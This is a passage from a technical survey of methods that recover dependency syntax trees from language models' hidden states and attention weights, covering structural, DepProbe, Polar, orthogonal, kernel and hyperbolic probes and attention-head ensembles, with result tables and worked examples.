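| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of layer 0 | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained LSTM on layer 0 | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
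| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The probe recovered about four in five edges from the trained models. On vectors without context it did much worse than linking each word to the next, so it can't build trees from the identity of the words alone. Depth is easier to guess from these vectors, which were enough to identify the root in more than half of the sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and some verbs are more likely to be the main one.

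The untrained LSTM is the most informative baseline for ELMo. Its random weights mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, which was enough to beat the chain by eleven points, though Hewitt and Manning found that most of its trees were simple variations on the chain. ELMo's layer 1, which is the same kind of network with trained weights, scored 17 points higher than the untrained LSTM. That difference is a fair estimate of what training contributed. The table has no such estimate for BERT because Hewitt and Manning didn't test a BERT with random weights.

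A DSpr also needs a baseline, because words that are far apart in a sentence tend to be far apart in the tree. Counting the words between them already gives a correlation of 0.58, while BERT-large reached 0.87. BERT-large's UUAS is highest at layer 15 and its DSpr at layer 16, but the differences are small.

These results support the claim that each trained model has a layer where, after a single linear map, squared distances between word vectors approximate tree distances. The approximation holds for newspaper sentences that the probe hasn't seen, and it is much closer than in any of the baselines. None of the models received parse trees in training. The match is far from exact, however. With 82.5% of edges correct, a sentence of twenty words would have about three wrong edges out of nineteen, so probably few trees of that length are completely correct, although Hewitt and Manning's abstract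 describes "entire syntax trees" as embedded in the vectors.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the structure B learned from the treebank, whether the models use these distances when they predict words, or whether distance is the best way to read out a tree. The paper's reviewers pointed out that a probe could instead predict each word's governor, as an ordinary graph-based parser does.

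### How many dimensions the tree takes up

The number of rows in B, k, limits how many dimensions of the hidden state the probe can use. With k = 64, the transformed vectors have 64 numbers, and any difference between two hidden states that B maps to zero has no effect on the predicted distance. Hewitt and Manning varied k and found that UUAS stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 for all three models, even though BERT-base has smaller hidden states than the other two. They had no explanation for this.

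A map to 64 dimensions uses about a sixteenth of the 1,024 dimensions in ELMo and BERT-large, leaving most of the space for other information. B also has only about 65,000 entries, compared with more than a million in a full square matrix, so there is less reason to suspect that the probe succeeds only because it has many parameters.

The figure of 64 dimensions is plausible because an exact Pythagorean embedding of a 50-word sentence takes 49, so 64 are enough for nearly any sentence in the newspaper. But the probe's distances are approximate, and an approximate embedding may need fewer dimensions, so the similarity between the numbers doesn't show that the models use a Pythagorean embedding.

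### Newer models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained the same distance probe on 32 open-weight models. The models, which include Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, are much newer than BERT but small by current standards, with up to eight billion parameters. The UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers, and in most models the best layer was in the first half of the network, whereas in BERT-large it was layer 15 of 24. T5 3B scored poorly in most layers but exceeded 70% in its best one, layer 13.

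These scores aren't directly comparable with those of 2019. Agarwal and colleagues used the Penn Treebank sentences, but with Universal Dependencies trees produced by an automatic parser. Their B had 256 rows. They also subtracted each word's initial vector (the input to the first layer) from its later hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. Any of these changes could affect the score, so a UUAS below BERT-large's 82.5% wouldn't show that a newer model represents syntax less well.

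Most of the newer models also predict text from left to right, which makes the probe's task harder. In "The chef who ran", such a model computes the vectors for "chef" and "who" before it reaches "ran", the word that connects them in the tree. The vectors can therefore encode the right distance only if the model anticipates a verb.

A difference of this kind appears in tests by Diego-Simón and colleagues, who generated sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", in which the noun next to the verb isn't its subject. For Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, a version of the probe that also predicts direction and labels produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It often linked the verb to both nouns, and so missed the link between "cat" and "by". The problem was somewhat less severe with BERT-large. In 2019, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* had given a more favourable impression, with four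 sentences in which a growing number of plural nouns separated the subject from its verb. The trees from BERT-large contained other errors, such as an article attached to a verb, but kept the subject and the verb close together.

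## Probes that recover edge direction, labels or a curved geometry

Distance and depth probes can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the two trees differ only in their labels. Two later probes, DepProbe and the Polar Probe, recover both labels and direction, using linear maps like the earlier ones. Other researchers left the labels out and changed how the probe measures distance. A higher score from one of these probes can mean that the hidden states encode more syntax than the structural probe found, or only that the new probe fits trees better.

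### DepProbe

Every word in a dependency tree has at most one incoming edge, so labelling the edges amounts to labelling the words. "Cat" is a subject in the first sentence and an object in the second, and "chases" gets the label "root" in both. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, use this to build DepProbe from two matrices. The first, B, predicts distances as in the structural probe. The second, L, turns a word's hidden state into 37 scores, one for each Universal Dependencies relation, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities:

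p(label k for word i) = softmax(Lhᵢ)ₖ

Training minimises the sum of two losses, the distance loss for B and, for L, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. DepProbe then builds the tree as follows:

1. Make the word with the highest probability of being the root the first word of the tree. Here it should be "chases".
2. Find the shortest predicted distance between a word in the tree and a word outside it. If this is the distance from "chases" to "cat", draw an edge from "chases" to "cat" and give "cat" its most probable label other than "root".
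3. Repeat the second step until the tree contains every word.

This is Prim's algorithm with a chosen starting word. The tree grows outwards from the root, so every edge points away from it, and DepProbe needs neither a depth probe nor the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm. But a wrong root reverses every edge on the path between it and the true root. If DepProbe predicted "ran" as the root of the chef sentence, "ran" would govern "chef" and "chef" would govern "was". Three of the eleven words would be wrong, even if all ten undirected edges were right.

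Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested DepProbe on 13 languages with multilingual BERT (mBERT), which has 12 layers. They compared it with a full neural parser and with DirProbe, their name for the combination of distance and depth probes that Kulmizev and colleagues introduced. The table gives averages for probes and parsers trained and tested on the same language, with punctuation included.

| Method | Trained parameters | UAS | LAS |
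|---|---|---|---|
| DepProbe | 127,000 | 67% | 60% |
| DirProbe | 197,000 | 70% | no labels |
| Full parser | 183 million | 91% | 88% |

DepProbe has fewer parameters than DirProbe because its matrix L has only 37 rows, while DirProbe's depth matrix has 128. DepProbe finds slightly fewer governors, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute to its simpler decoding.

The gap between the probes and the full parser is hard to interpret because training the parser also changes mBERT, while the probes use frozen hidden states. Some of what the parser gets right may be missing from those states, and some may be there in a form that a linear map can't extract. DepProbe labels determiners, auxiliaries and other function words about as well as the parser does, probably because each of these relations involves a small set of words. Consistent with this, it labels 85% of linking verbs correctly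 in English, where the word is nearly always a form of "be", but 65% in Japanese, where more words can fill the role. DepProbe does worse on clauses that serve as subjects or objects, and its accuracy on the root is 14 percentage points lower than the parser's.

A word's label depends partly on which word it is, so predicting labels correctly is weak evidence that a model has analysed the sentence. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) tested this by training DepProbe on mBERT's input vectors, which contain no context, and on copies of the model with random weights. The hidden states of trained models beat all these baselines by at least 15.9 points of LAS, so DepProbe does detect something that the model learned about sentences. But the input vectors alone predicted labels fairly well, and governors much less well.

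The same difference appears between two English models. DepProbe labelled 85.9% of words correctly with RoBERTa, which has access to the whole sentence, and 82.4% with GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. It identified the correct governor for 70.9% of words with RoBERTa and 53.1% with GPT-2. GPT-2 often computes a word's hidden state before it reaches the word's governor, which hurts attachment far more than labelling. Arps and colleagues note that earlier work with undirected, unlabelled trees had found GPT-2 on a par with models like BERT, so whether a difference between models appears can depend on the choice of probe.

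DepProbe can also help choose which treebank to train a parser on when the target language has none. Training a full parser on every candidate language takes a lot of compute. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that DepProbe's LAS ranks two candidate treebanks in the same order as the full parser's LAS about 94% of the time, compared with about 86% for a ranking based on the languages' known grammatical features.

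### The Polar Probe

DepProbe predicts the label of a grammatical relation from one word's hidden state, although the relation holds between two words. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) looked for the label in the difference between the two words' hidden states. They hypothesised that, after a linear map, the length of this difference vector encodes whether the words are linked, and its direction encodes the label and which word is the governor. This resembles polar coordinates, which describe a point by a distance and an angle.

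For each gold edge, let s be the governor's hidden state minus the dependent's. The mapped vectors Bs of two edges with the same label should point the same way, and those of two edges with different labels should be perpendicular. The angular loss measures how far this is from being true:

L_A = average over pairs of edges of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

The target t is 1 if the two edges have the same label and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues multiply this loss by 10, add it to the loss of the structural probe and train a single matrix on the sum.

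After training, they average the mapped vectors of all training edges with the same label to get a prototype for that label. To parse a new sentence, they build the minimum spanning tree from the squared distances, as before, and compare each edge's difference vector with every prototype. The prototype with the largest absolute cosine gives the edge's label, and the sign of that cosine gives its direction.

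A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose that the prototype for subjects is (1, 0) and the prototype for objects is (0, 1), and that B maps the three main words of "The cat chases the mouse" to these points:

| Word | Bh |
|---|---|
| chases | (0, 0) |
| cat | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| mouse | (0, −1) |

The squared distance from "chases" to each noun is 1, and the squared distance between the nouns is 3.2, so the spanning tree links both nouns to the verb. For the first edge, subtracting "chases" from "cat" gives (−0.8, 0.6). Its cosine is −0.8 with the subject prototype and 0.6 with the object prototype. The subject cosine is larger in absolute value, so the label is "subject". Its negative sign means that the governor was subtracted from the dependent, so "chases" governs "cat". For the second edge, subtracting "chases" from "mouse" gives (0, −1), with cosines of 0 and −1,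 so the label is "object" and "chases" is again the governor. Subtracting in the opposite order would flip every sign and give the same tree.

In "The mouse chases the cat", the nouns would swap positions. All the distances would stay the same, but the labels would change places.

The positions in the table aren't ideal. Subtracting the dependent's position from the governor's, as the loss requires, gives (0.8, −0.6) for the subject edge and (0, 1) for the object edge. Their cosine is −0.6 when it should be 0, so this pair adds 0.36 to the angular loss before averaging. Moving "cat" to (−1, 0) would remove this error and reduce the squared distance between the nouns from 3.2 to 2, which is their tree distance.

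The two losses sometimes conflict. In "big red ball", both adjectives depend on "ball" and have the same label. If both edges had length 1 and pointed the same way, the adjectives would land on the same point, at distance 0 instead of their tree distance of 2. No matrix can satisfy both losses exactly on such phrases, so training must compromise. In practice this hardly lowers accuracy, since Diego-Simón and colleagues found about the same UUAS for the Polar Probe as for the structural probe.

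The Polar Probe's gain is in labels and direction. On English web text, with hidden states from layer 16, it reached an LAS of 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, its LAS was about 90% higher in relative terms than the structural probe's. This comparison favors the Polar Probe because the structural probe was not trained to separate labels.

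Other baselines are more informative. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two edges with the same label have a higher cosine similarity than two edges with different labels. Chance is 50%.

| Vectors compared | Same-label pair has the higher cosine |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95% |
| Hidden states without a probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar Probe on a model with random weights | 50% |

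The last row shows that the linear map's ability to separate the labels depends on the vectors it receives. The 80% for raw hidden states shows that the labels are already partly separated before any probe is trained. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because words of the same part of speech cluster together, so subtracting a noun's vector from a verb's tends to give a similar result. This clustering may also explain part of the 95%. A baseline with a trained model's input vectors, like the one Arps and colleagues used, would have helped to distinguish knowledge of word classes from knowledge of the sentence.

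The additional training on labels may also make the distances slightly more robust. When Diego-Simón and colleagues later tested the probes on controlled sentences, the Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's as more words separated the subject from the verb.

### Rotation and scaling

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, rewrote the structural probe to make it easier to see which parts of the hidden state it uses. Any matrix B can be written as B = UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (they only rotate or reflect) and D stretches or shrinks each axis separately. U acts last, and rotating all the mapped vectors together leaves their distances unchanged, so U can go. This leaves

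d(i, j)² = ‖d̄ ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where d̄ is a list of scaling factors, one per axis, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the earlier made-up example, where B dropped the third number of each hidden state, no rotation was needed and the scaling factors were 1, 1 and 0. Limisiewicz and Mareček train V and d̄ directly, with a penalty that keeps V close to orthogonal.

The new form can express the same distances as the old one, so it should score about the same. On BERT-large, the correlation between predicted and true tree distances was 0.842, against 0.843 for the ordinary structural probe. The new probe was less prone to memorisation, which is an advantage of the probe rather than a finding about BERT. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained both probes on randomly generated trees, the distance correlation on the training sentences was 0.220 for the new probe and 0.242 for the old one.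 For depth, the figures were 0.136 and 0.206.

Most of the scaling factors learned for BERT shrank to almost zero, leaving 189 of 1,024 directions for distance and 137 for depth, and removing the rest made no difference to the results. With a further penalty on non-zero factors, a single direction was enough for a depth correlation of 0.822. Distance needed more directions, with a correlation of 0.784 from 21 and 0.746 from 14. That makes sense, because words at the same depth can share a value on a depth scale but still have to lie apart from each other in the tree.

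These directions are not individual entries of the hidden state. When Limisiewicz and Mareček left out the rotation and trained only the scaling factors, the distance correlation fell to 0.513.

They also trained one rotation for several tasks at once, with separate scaling factors for each. One task was to predict distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, from general to specific. Dependency distance used 126 directions in this setting, sharing 48 with dependency depth, 23 with the linear distance between words, and none with the WordNet tasks. The correlation for dependency distance dropped only to 0.832, so syntax and this kind of word meaning can be separated in BERT-large's hidden states with almost no loss.

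### A non-linear distance

A linear map might miss structure that the model encodes in some other way. A neural network could look for it, but it would have many more parameters, and the comparison would be unfair. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, avoided this by using kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if the vectors had first gone through a non-linear transformation. Their probe still has only the matrix B to learn. The most successful version uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives

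d_RBF(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is a fixed scale. The squared distance is 0 for identical vectors and approaches 2 as they move apart, but never exceeds it.

White and colleagues tested the probe on the last layer of mBERT in six languages. UUAS rose in all of them, by 2.6 points in Basque, 4.8 in English and as much as 8.4 in Tamil, but the distance correlation (DSpr) fell in English, Finnish and Korean. Two other non-linear kernels brought no consistent improvement. White and colleagues concluded that mBERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They also noted that the RBF kernel resembles the formula for attention weights, which likewise takes the exponential of a product of two mapped vectors. The resemblance is close only if all the mapped vectors have length 1, and attention uses two matrices where the probe uses one.

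The scores don't support the conclusion about non-linear encoding. The RBF distance between two words always increases with ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖, so the RBF and linear probes rank pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree and DSpr depend only on that order, so for any given B the two probes produce the same trees and have the same UUAS and DSpr. The RBF probe's improvement must therefore come from training, which arrived at a different B.

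White and colleagues give a likely reason for this result. Since the RBF distance is bounded, it can't match large tree distances, and pairs that are already far apart have almost no influence on further training. Training then concentrates on words that are close in the tree, whereas the ordinary loss gives each edge no more weight than any other pair of words. A loss that favours close pairs should raise UUAS and lower DSpr, as happened in three of the six languages. White and colleagues also added penalties on the size or rank of the matrix, which may have helped. The result suggests that probes trained with the ordinary loss recover fewer edges than a linear map can.

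There is little independent evidence on the size of the gain. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, couldn't reproduce the probe because they found its distance calculation unclear. They tried a variant that applies the exponential to each word separately. On the last layer, it raised UUAS from 66.7% to 69.7% for BERT-base but only from 60.1% to 60.8% for BERT-large. Their formula is different, so these figures neither confirm nor refute the earlier ones.

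### Hyperbolic space

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, measured distances in hyperbolic space, which is curved, instead of ordinary (Euclidean) space. This can change how pairs of words rank by distance. If every word in a tree had three dependents, there would be 3 words at depth 1, 9 at depth 2 and 27 at depth 3, so the number of words would grow exponentially with depth. The volume of a hyperbolic ball also grows exponentially with its radius, whereas the volume of a Euclidean ball grows only as a power of its radius.

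Chen and colleagues use the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which all points lie inside a ball of radius 1 and distances grow towards the edge. The distance from the centre to a point x is 2 artanh(‖x‖), so a point halfway to the edge is 1.1 from the centre, a point nine tenths of the way is 2.9 from it, and the edge is infinitely far away.

Shortest paths in hyperbolic space bend towards the centre. Two points at distance 5 from the centre, in perpendicular directions, are 9.3 apart, compared with 7.1 in Euclidean space. That is only slightly shorter than the path through the centre, which has length 10. Similarly, the path between two words on different branches of a tree must pass through the word where the branches meet.

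The probe first applies a linear map P to get a vector v = Ph with 64 numbers. The exponential map then places v inside the ball:

exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v/‖v‖

It keeps the direction of v but shrinks its length to below 1, so a vector of length 2 ends up with length 0.96. A second 64-by-64 matrix follows, which Chen and colleagues describe as redundant in theory but useful for stable training. The loss is the same as the structural probe's, except that it uses squared hyperbolic distances instead of squared Euclidean ones. The table compares UUAS on the Penn Treebank.

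| Source of the vectors | Structural probe | Hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| Word positions only | 48.9% | 45.7% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 83.7% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 85.9% |

DSpr also rose, for example from 0.85 to 0.88 for BERT-base. The improvement was greater for long sentences, and the probe was better at finding edge types that tend to span many words.

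The hyperbolic probe did no better than the structural probe on the two baselines, so it doesn't construct trees where the vectors contain none. To illustrate a probe that does, Chen and colleagues added a recurrent layer, which can combine information from different words. When they trained the hyperbolic probe on distance and depth together, this layer raised its UUAS on ELMo's layer 0 from 19.3% to 74.1%. A probe with this layer has learned to parse, so its score is weak evidence about what the vectors contain.

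The depth results are a reason for caution about attributing the gain in UUAS to curvature. The hyperbolic depth probe found the root in 91.3% of sentences for BERT-base, against 88.0% for the Euclidean one. But the exponential map puts v at a hyperbolic distance of exactly 2‖v‖ from the centre, so the predicted depth is the squared length of a linearly mapped vector, as in the Euclidean probe. The two depth probes therefore compute the same function, and curvature can't explain the difference between them. The Euclidean figures match those that Hewitt and Manning published in 2019, so a difference in training is a more likely explanation, and it may also have contributed to the gain in UUAS.

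The evidence that curvature matters is better for distances. As Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, their hyperbolic probe's scores approached those of the Euclidean probe. When they trained both probes on distance and depth together, the hyperbolic probe again had the higher UUAS for BERT-base (78.2% against 73.8%).

Even so, a better fit in hyperbolic space doesn't mean that BERT's own representation of syntax is hyperbolic, and Chen and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion. The usual argument that trees don't fit Euclidean space doesn't apply here, because both probes use squared distances. Hyperbolic space may simply allow a good approximation with fewer dimensions, which would explain why the hyperbolic probe's advantage was largest when both probes had very few dimensions.

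## Trees read from attention weights

The probes described so far all learn their maps from gold trees, so it is hard to tell how much of the structure comes from the probe's training. Attention weights can be turned into trees without a trained probe. For each sentence, an attention head produces a table with one weight for every ordered pair of tokens, and a decoder can build a tree from this table. Researchers still need gold trees, but mainly to choose which of a model's hundreds of heads to use.

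A head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where q is a query, k is a key and d is the number of entries in each. Dividing by the sum makes every row of the table add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results to get its output for token i. Trees read from attention use the weights and ignore the values.

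### From an attention matrix to a tree

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, use a procedure typical of this work. For example, the tokenizer might split the last word of "Maria cooks linguine" into "lingu" and "ine". The first step is to delete from the attention matrix the rows and columns for the markers that BERT adds at the beginning and end of the sentence. With made-up weights, this leaves the following table, in which each row gives one token's attention weights. The rows add up to less than 1 because the weights on the markers have been removed.

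| | Maria | cooks | lingu | ine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cooks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| lingu | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ine | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Next, Ravishankar and colleagues combine the subword weights into word weights. They sum the columns of a word's pieces, which keeps all the attention the word receives, and average the rows, so that a split word doesn't give out more attention than a whole one. The attention from "cooks" to "linguine" is now 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the attention from "linguine" to "cooks" is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3.

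| | Maria | cooks | linguine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| cooks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| linguine | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In some heads governors attend to their dependents, and in others the reverse happens. To treat both kinds alike, Ravishankar and colleagues multiply each weight by the weight in the opposite direction. This gives scores of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "Maria" and "cooks", 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for "cooks" and "linguine", and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "Maria" and "linguine". The highest-scoring spanning tree links both nouns to the verb, as the gold tree does.

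Multiplying the two attention weights between a pair of words favours mutual attention. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 give a score of 0.16, while weights of 0.7 and 0.1, which have the same sum, give 0.07. The product is also the same in both directions, so the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm finds the same edges as Prim's, and the trees can be evaluated only with UUAS, which ignores direction.

Multiplying the two attention weights for each pair of words doesn't work for left-to-right models, because one of the weights is always zero. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adapts attention scoring to these models by using only the nonzero weight.

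### Early results from single heads

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, extracted trees from translation models before anyone had tried it with BERT. They examined the encoder, which processes the source sentence. It had six layers of eight heads, so they got 48 trees per sentence. They used a vocabulary of 100,000 whole words, so they had no subwords to merge. They gave the tree-extraction algorithm the gold root.

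Raganato and Tiedemann's best head reached a UAS of 38.9% on English, according to the comparison in Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*. A chain that attaches each word to its neighbour on one side, also with the gold root, scored 35.5%. The margin is small, and the best head was picked by its score on the test sentences themselves. Raganato and Tiedemann also observed that specific heads mark specific dependency relations, and this finding has held up better.

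Kevin Clark and colleagues found the same in BERT in 2019. According to Ravishankar and colleagues, the whole trees were again poor, but some heads tracked a single relation much more accurately than a rule based on fixed positions. Htut and colleagues replicated this with BERT-large, which has 384 heads. They used each word's highest attention weight, without building a tree, and ignored the direction of the links. The table shows the best head for each relation on English sentences. The positional rule links words at the most common distance for that relation, and the last column comes from a BERT-large with random weights.

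| Relation | BERT-large | Positional rule | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3% | 56.7% | 12.6% |
| Preposition or other case marker | 88.8% | 38.7% | 13.7% |
| Object | 86.4% | 40.5% | 12.9% |
| Adjective | 84.0% | 78.7% | 11.1% |
| Adverb | 62.6% | 57.6% | 11.8% |
| Subject | 60.7% | 40.4% | 16.8% |
| Adverbial clause | 26.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |

Choosing the best of 384 heads raises any score, but the random model had the same advantage and stayed below 20% on all these relations, so selection can't account for the high scores. The positional rule, which uses no model, is a harder baseline to beat. The best head for objects beats it easily, but the best head for adjectives does so by only five points.

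The results were much weaker for whole trees. BERT's best heads clearly beat the random model but only slightly beat the baseline that links neighbouring words in a chain, even though only the decoder had the gold root. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has heads that specialise in some relations but none that parses whole sentences.

They also tested whether further training changes this. Training BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical made little difference. Training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised the best score for adverbial clauses from 26.6% to 34.5%, and for clausal subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. The second gain probably comes from only four clauses. All the percentages for clausal subjects are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the treebank contains only 27 of them.

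### Why a good head can produce a poor tree

Suppose a head links every article to its noun. In "The cat chases the mouse", it finds both determiner edges, so its accuracy on determiners is 100%. A tree also needs an edge from each noun to the verb. But the head may give nearly all the attention of "cat", "chases" and "mouse" to BERT's special tokens, which the procedure discards. The decoder then chooses the remaining edges from tiny leftover weights that may mean nothing.

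The accuracy for a relation also measures only recall, since it counts the gold edges a head finds and ignores the wrong links it makes elsewhere. A head in which every word attends to the next one would find most English determiner edges but also link many words that don't belong together. In a spanning tree, these wrong links compete with the right ones.

When each word is linked to the word it attends to most, the direction of attention also limits which dependencies can be found. If governors attend to dependents, this method finds at most one dependent per governor, even though a verb can have a subject, an object and several adverbs. One link per word is enough for a tree if dependents attend to governors, because each word has at most one governor.

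Some researchers combine the results of specialist attention heads into one score without building a tree. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) picks the best head for each relation, then computes the share of all words for which that head finds the right governor. This yields a UAS, but it isn't comparable with a parser's because the procedure is given each word's relation in advance, while a parser has to work it out.

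### Combining heads

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček found that even a single relation may be split among heads. In English BERT-base, one head links adjectives to nouns at most two positions away, and another links them over longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". They therefore average the attention matrices of several heads. For each relation and direction, they rank the 144 heads by accuracy and go down the list, adding a head whenever it improves the accuracy of the average. Once they have four heads, a new head can only replace an earlier one.

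To build a labelled tree, Limisiewicz and colleagues combine these averages:

1. For each of twelve relations, take one matrix in which dependents attend to governors and one in which governors attend to dependents. Transpose the first so that both have governors in the rows, and combine them with a geometric mean that gives more weight to the more accurate direction.
2. For each pair of words, keep the highest score among the twelve relations and remember which relation it came from.
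3. Set the scores for edges into the gold root to zero, so that it becomes the root of the tree.
4. Run the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm and give each edge the relation remembered in step 2.

They chose heads on 1,000 automatically parsed sentences from the European Parliament and tested the trees on a separate English treebank.

| Method | Heads used | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours | none | 35.5% | – |
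| Best single head | 1 | 37.2% | – |
| One head per relation and direction | 15 | 37.4% | 9.5% |
| Up to four heads per direction, relations ignored | 8 | 51.2% | – |
| Up to four heads per relation and direction | 48 | 52.0% | 21.7% |

Averaging accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Separate specialists for each relation added only 0.2 points with one head per relation and 0.8 points with four. Limisiewicz and colleagues take the gain as evidence that syntactic information is spread across many heads. Averaging may also help simply because another head can supply a usable weight when one gives most of a word's attention to the markers. The labels are much less accurate than the edges, and fewer than half of the correctly attached words get the right label.

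This method learns far less from the treebank than a structural probe does. It makes at most 96 choices, each from 144 attention heads, while the probes in the previous sections fit tens of thousands of real numbers. But the amount of annotation matters more than Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest. They call the performance with only 20 sentences "competitive", although UAS drops from 52.0% to 43.6%.

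The gold root also raises the scores. In a twenty-word sentence, it gives the correct answer for one word, which is 5% of the UAS if the score counts the root. The chain in the table also uses the gold root, so the comparison within the table is fair.

### Heads that follow a different convention

Before measuring the accuracy of individual heads, Limisiewicz and colleagues changed three conventions of Universal Dependencies to match what they had seen in BERT's attention. They made linking verbs such as "is" the root, as in the tree for the chef sentence, treated "there" in "there is a spoon" as a subject, and attached each item in a list to the one before it. For the ensemble of heads in which verbs attend to their subjects, these changes raised accuracy from 70.1% to 76.0%.

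Changing the gold standard after looking at the model makes a good match easier to find. But Limisiewicz and colleagues used the original annotation for their trees, so the UAS of 52.0% doesn't depend on the changes. The changes also didn't always raise accuracy, which fell from 58.6% to 24.1% for clausal subjects attending to their governors.

Newer models show a similar mismatch. *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) looked for heads that link words two or three edges apart. In "He sat on the chair", Universal Dependencies attaches "chair" to "sat" and "on" to "chair", so "sat" and "on" are two edges apart. In Llama 3 8B, the best head for pairs like "sat" and "on" found 69.5% of them, while the best head for pairs like "sat" and "chair" found 31.1%. In schemes where prepositions govern nouns, a single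 edge joins "sat" and "on".

Part of the difference comes from position, because "on" is next to "sat" and "chair" isn't. When Sashida and colleagues left out neighbouring words, the first figure fell to 48.8% but stayed clearly above the second, which barely changed. For phrases such as "book of science", the advantage disappeared. Llama's best head linked "book" to "of" in 82.9% of all such pairs but in only 41.5% of those that weren't neighbours, below the 45.1% for linking "book" to "science". About 85% of the "book of" pairs in the corpus are neighbours, so a head that attends to the previous word would find most of them.

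### Other languages

English has fairly rigid word order, which makes it easy to confuse syntax with position. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore applied the procedure to all 144 heads of multilingual BERT in 18 languages, using translations of the same 1,000 sentences. The table gives UUAS for some of these languages. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which they trained the model further as part of a parser.

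| Language | Neighbours linked | Best head | Best head after parser training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40% | 53% | 78% |
| English | 36% | 47% | 71% |
| Finnish | 42% | 48% | 66% |
| Turkish | 52% | 55% | 55% |
| Korean | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| French | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Japanese | 43% | 45% | 42% |
| Chinese | 41% | 42% | 38% |

Before the parser training, the best head beat the chain in all 18 languages. In French, Italian and Chinese the margin was one point, which could easily come from picking the best of 144 heads on the same sentences used for scoring. The margins of 11 to 13 points in English, German, Czech and Swedish were too large to come from that selection alone. The eighth head of layer 10 was the best in these four languages and in three others, which would be unlikely if the choice were random.

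Individual relations provide better evidence that some heads track grammatical relations. In English, the subject is usually close to the verb, and the best positional rule finds 39% of subjects. In Hindi, the object and its modifiers often come between the subject and the verb, and the rule finds only 10%. But the same head, the ninth in layer 3, finds 60% of subjects in English and 52% in Hindi, which it could not do if it tracked only position.

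The ensembles of Limisiewicz and colleagues gave worse results for some of these languages. With multilingual BERT, their trees scored a UAS of 51.0% for English, but only 29.3% for Turkish and 28.8% for Korean, well below the 38.8% and 49.3% scored by chains of neighbours. Directed scores such as UAS are stricter than UUAS, but differences between treebanks may also have lowered the Korean score. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the attention heads for Korean on one treebank and tested them on another, and Ravishankar and colleagues excluded Korean from a similar comparison because the annotation differs between treebanks.

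### Training attention to hold a tree

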